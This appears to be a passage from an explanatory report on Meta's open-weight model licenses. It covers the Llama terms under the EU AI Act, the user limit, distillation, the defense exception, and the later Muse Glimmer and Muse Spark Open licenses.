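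Llama's weights are public and free to download, but its license doesn't qualify as free and open-source under EU law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines list restrictions based on a company's number of users among the terms that disqualify a license, and Llama's has a 700 million user limit. Llama 4's license is even more clearly disqualified because it gives EU developers no right to use or modify the model. The list of prohibited uses is a weaker reason for disqualification than it was for the Open Source Initiative, since the Commission allows some safety-based restrictions.

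The guidelines don't bind courts. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. Meta loses little by failing the test, because the exemption would spare it two sets of documents and it already publishes much of that information in its model cards.

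Models with systemic risk get no exemption under any license. Lawmakers excused open-source providers from some paperwork because publishing a model already reveals much of what the paperwork would contain. Publication doesn't make a very capable model less dangerous, so its provider must still assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The largest Llama 3.1 model would therefore not qualify for the exemption even under Apache 2.0. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) made the same point about Meta's newer Muse Spark models.

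EU developers who fine-tune the text-only Llama models rarely take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, they generally do so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### Does the exclusion still apply?

The exclusion was still in force in August 2026, when Meta's FAQ listed it for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including all the Llama versions, into compliance.

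The original reason for the exclusion has weakened, because the Irish regulator let Meta's training plan go ahead in 2025. Meta has since released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model whose license has no EU exclusion, so it evidently no longer sees EU law as a general bar to licensing such models there. It has not extended the same terms to the older Llama models. An EU company can ask Meta for permission to build on Llama 4, but it has no right to a license.

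## How closely did the terms follow Meta's strategy?

Meta set out its strategy most fully on 23 July 2024, the day it released Llama 3.1. In an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why a company would give away models that cost so much to train. He wrote little about the license there, so other evidence is needed to link his aims to particular clauses. Meta has stated the link itself for a few clauses. For others, a commentator has inferred it or the only evidence is timing.

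### What Zuckerberg wanted from open models

One aim of Meta's strategy was independence. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, where Apple sets the rules, and Zuckerberg didn't want another company to have similar control over the AI that Meta depends on. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* put this reason first.

He also wanted Llama to become an industry standard, as the Linux operating system had. Outside developers would then write tools for Llama, chip makers would tune their hardware to it, and Meta would benefit from their work. That could happen only if many other companies used Llama. He argued that giving models away wouldn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't make its money by selling access to them.

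These aims explain why Meta made Llama free and let companies build products on it, but not why it set branding rules. Linux spread to billions of Android phones without requiring their makers to print its name on the box. The EU exclusion works against the aims, because a model is unlikely to become a world standard if companies in 27 countries may not build on it. Meta cited regulation as its reason for the exclusion.

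### Distillation in exchange for the name

Meta did explain why it lifted the ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented the change alongside the new 405-billion-parameter model, and said Meta hoped the release would encourage work on synthetic data and distillation. Meta acknowledged that the average developer would find a model of that size hard to use. Training a smaller model on its outputs was a way to benefit from it without running it every day. In VentureBeat's *Meta unleashes its most powerful AI model, Llama 3.1, with 405B parameters*, Meta's Ragavan Srinivasan said the large model was best thought of as a teacher.

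The announcement doesn't mention the naming rule, which Meta extended in the same license to cover models trained on Llama outputs. The idea that Meta permitted this training in exchange for use of the Llama name is therefore an inference from the license text.

That's a reasonable inference, because the Llama 3 license already let developers use the larger model's outputs to improve the smaller one, since both belonged to the Llama 3 family. The new permission mattered only to people who wanted to improve some other language model. That model might share nothing with Llama's design, so its users wouldn't necessarily add to the tools and hardware support that Zuckerberg hoped for. The main thing Meta asked for in return was use of the Llama name.

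There is no good evidence that this spread the brand. The best-known outside models with "Llama" in their names, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and DeepSeek's distilled models, are fine-tuned versions of Llama, which the Llama 3 license's naming rule already covered. Outsiders often can't identify separate models trained on Llama's outputs, so nobody can count how many should carry the name but don't.

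The permission itself probably helped Meta more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so Meta could now offer developers something its closed rivals didn't. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, a post on his widely read blog, the software developer Willison called the change significant and said he was "really pleased" by it. But Llama had already spread widely under the stricter terms, with more than 300 million downloads by Meta's count on the day of the announcement.

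### The user limit and large rivals

Zuckerberg explained the 700 million user limit on an earnings call in July 2023, about a week after Llama 2 came out. He said Meta should get part of the revenue if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google were going to resell Llama through their cloud services. The limit would make them come to Meta for a deal. He didn't expect much money from this in the near term.

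The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered Llama 3.1 on the day of its release, according to Meta. In March 2025, a court filing in a copyright suit against Meta disclosed that it shares in the revenue of companies that host Llama. Zuckerberg's point about not selling access therefore needs qualifying, because Meta earned money when other companies sold it.

The Open Source Initiative and others have treated the limit as a restriction on competitors. This is an inference, and it fits some competitors better than others. A social network or messaging company with more than 700 million users is almost certainly a rival of Meta's, and Meta may refuse it a license for any reason, but no refusal seems to be on public record.

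The limit did not restrict companies that compete with Meta mainly on models. OpenAI reported about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and Anthropic and Mistral had far fewer, so all three could have licensed Llama 3.1 without asking Meta. The ban on using Llama to improve other language models had restricted them, but Meta had just dropped it.

### An exception for US national security

On 4 November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US government agencies working on defense, and to their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was building on Llama to help technicians diagnose faults in aircraft. Scale AI, which prepares training data and also works for the military, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks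 such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

The acceptable use policy forbids military uses, and planning operations against an adversary is plainly one. Clegg doesn't mention the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had "granted approval", which is probably the best way to reconcile the policy with Clegg's statement. A licensor may allow a particular licensee to do what its standard contract forbids, and Meta's FAQ invites such requests. But Meta didn't write the exception into the policy's list of prohibited uses, and five months later it again listed military use and espionage among the prohibited uses of Llama 4.

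A small drone maker with a US Navy contract therefore has two conflicting documents from Meta. If Meta objected, the drone maker could point to Clegg's public statement, but written permission would be safer. A foreign defense ministry couldn't rely on the statement, although Meta later extended the offer to some allied governments.

Clegg said he expected one open standard for AI to emerge worldwide and wanted it to be American, not Chinese. In the Fortune article *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) inferred a more defensive aim. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence, on an old Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the case as a reason for export controls on AI. Such controls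 could limit Meta's freedom to publish weights, so the company had good reason to persuade Washington that open models help US security.

Meyer doubted that Meta was reacting to the Reuters report itself, because the company could hardly have signed up so many partners in a couple of days. The two events are linked only by timing.

The ban did not stop the Chinese researchers, who had the weights, but it made their use unauthorized. Meta authorized similar work by American contractors. A standard open-source license would have given both groups the same rights. Whatever Meta's original reason for the ban, keeping it lets the company choose which armed forces may use Llama.

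### Meta's change of course after Llama 4

Llama 4 disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a high leaderboard score from an experimental version of Maverick that differed from the one it released. A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the reception of the whole Llama family as "middling", both among users and in independent rankings.

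In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he added that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In his essay a year earlier, he had argued that open-sourcing a model did not give away a great advantage.

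Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed, so nobody outside the company could download its weights. Meta released it on 8 April 2026 through its own app and website, with a private preview for selected developers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* that Meta introduced a paid tier for developers in July with an updated version of the model. Because Meta was now selling access to its models directly, one of Zuckerberg's arguments for giving them away no longer held.

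Zuckerberg gave safety and competition as reasons for being more selective. The only evidence that Llama 4's poor reception also contributed is the order of events. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* inferred that Meta had turned to closed models to chase Anthropic and OpenAI.

The wholly closed phase lasted four months. On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters distilled from Muse. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October with 816 billion parameters. Constellation Research thought Meta was responding to the rising expense of running AI and to companies' desire to control the models they used. Meta's stated reason, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), was that everyone should have access to the best models and the freedom to run them anywhere.

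But Meta didn't open its best model. Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). By October Meta had moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 and the more advanced Muse Wonder. It kept Muse Wonder closed, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. That matches what Zuckerberg had said in July 2025.

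### The two Muse licenses

Meta released its two open-weight Muse models under very different terms. Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, while Muse Spark Open is under a new contract, the Muse Model License.

| | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
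| Credit on display | "Built with Llama" | None; copies must keep the license and notices | "Built with Muse" (Lambert) or "Built with Muse Spark Open" (Riley) |
| Naming rule | Name must begin with "Llama" | None | None reported |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | None in Apache 2.0 | Yes; bans include military use and critical infrastructure |
| Outputs | A model trained on them must have a "Llama" name | No terms | The license's terms extend to outputs (Lambert) |
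| Who needs a separate license | Companies with over 700 million monthly users just before the release | Nobody | Companies above a $20 million revenue threshold; reports differ on the details |
| Developers based in the EU | No license for the multimodal models | No exclusion | No exclusion reported |

The "none reported" entries are weak evidence because Lambert and Riley both summarize the Muse Model License briefly. They could have omitted a clause, especially one outside the main license, where Llama 4's EU exclusion was.

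The terms for Muse Glimmer are also somewhat unclear. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists only Apache 2.0 as the license, but Baseten, a company that hosts models, says on its page *Meta AI* that a usage policy also applies. Apache 2.0 contains no list of prohibited uses.

Riley and Lambert give different accounts of the revenue threshold. According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, counted across the whole business of any company that deploys the model.

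The difference would matter to many companies. A startup that earns $50 million a year by hosting models would need Meta's agreement by Riley's account. By Lambert's it wouldn't, because it makes only about $4 million a month. A bank with $1 billion in annual revenue that puts the model in a chatbot for its customers would need a license by Lambert's account but not by Riley's.

Riley's version seems more likely, because Lambert himself says the purpose of such thresholds is to share in hosting revenue, and a rule about hosting companies fits that purpose. Meta's announcement doesn't settle the question, because Meta mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

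On either account, a company can grow past the revenue threshold after it has built its business on the model, whereas Llama's user limit depends on how many users a company had in a single month before the release.

The Muse Model License's terms on outputs may be more restrictive than Llama 3.1's. Since July 2024, developers who train a separate model on Llama's outputs have had to include "Llama" in its name, but have had few other obligations to Meta. According to Lambert, the Muse Model License also applies its credit requirement, revenue threshold and use policy to outputs, so developers can't be sure it's safe to use the model to make synthetic data. Meta had promoted that use when it released Llama 3.1.

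### Do custom licenses help or hurt Meta?

The case for the Muse Model License is mostly about hosting. Muse Spark Open is too large for an ordinary computer (Meta ran it on two linked Mac Studios with about a terabyte of memory between them), so most developers will pay a company such as Together AI or Fireworks to run it. Under Apache 2.0, those companies could keep everything they earned from a model that Meta paid to train.

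A revenue threshold leads the larger hosts to make a deal with Meta, as the user limit did with the big cloud companies. It also covers specialist hosts, which may have substantial revenue but far fewer than 700 million users. Lambert says other prominent developers of open-weight models set revenue thresholds for the same reason.

This may also explain why Meta was so generous with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face found that a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the model at full precision, and compressed versions run on personal computers. Many users won't need a host, so Meta gives up less by letting hosts keep the revenue. But Meta hasn't explained the choice, and Glimmer's license could equally be an attempt to win back developers after four months of closed models.

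Lambert calls custom licenses an "unnecessary strategic risk" for developers trying to regain users, such as Meta. He argues that if anything holds Muse Spark Open back, it will be the license, which is complex and leaves companies unsure about synthetic data.

He also concedes that licenses haven't determined which models people adopt so far. He expects many people to build on Muse Spark Open anyway, and some of them to ignore its terms. Llama's 300 million downloads by July 2024, all under custom licenses, support his point about adoption.

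That history may be a poor guide to 2026, because Meta now has stronger competition among open-weight models. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, that came out months earlier. A company whose lawyers dislike Meta's terms can choose a better model if it's willing to use a Chinese one. Many aren't, according to Lambert, who finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and performance. Meta can probably impose a more demanding license as long as that preference lasts and few American models are nearly as good as its own.
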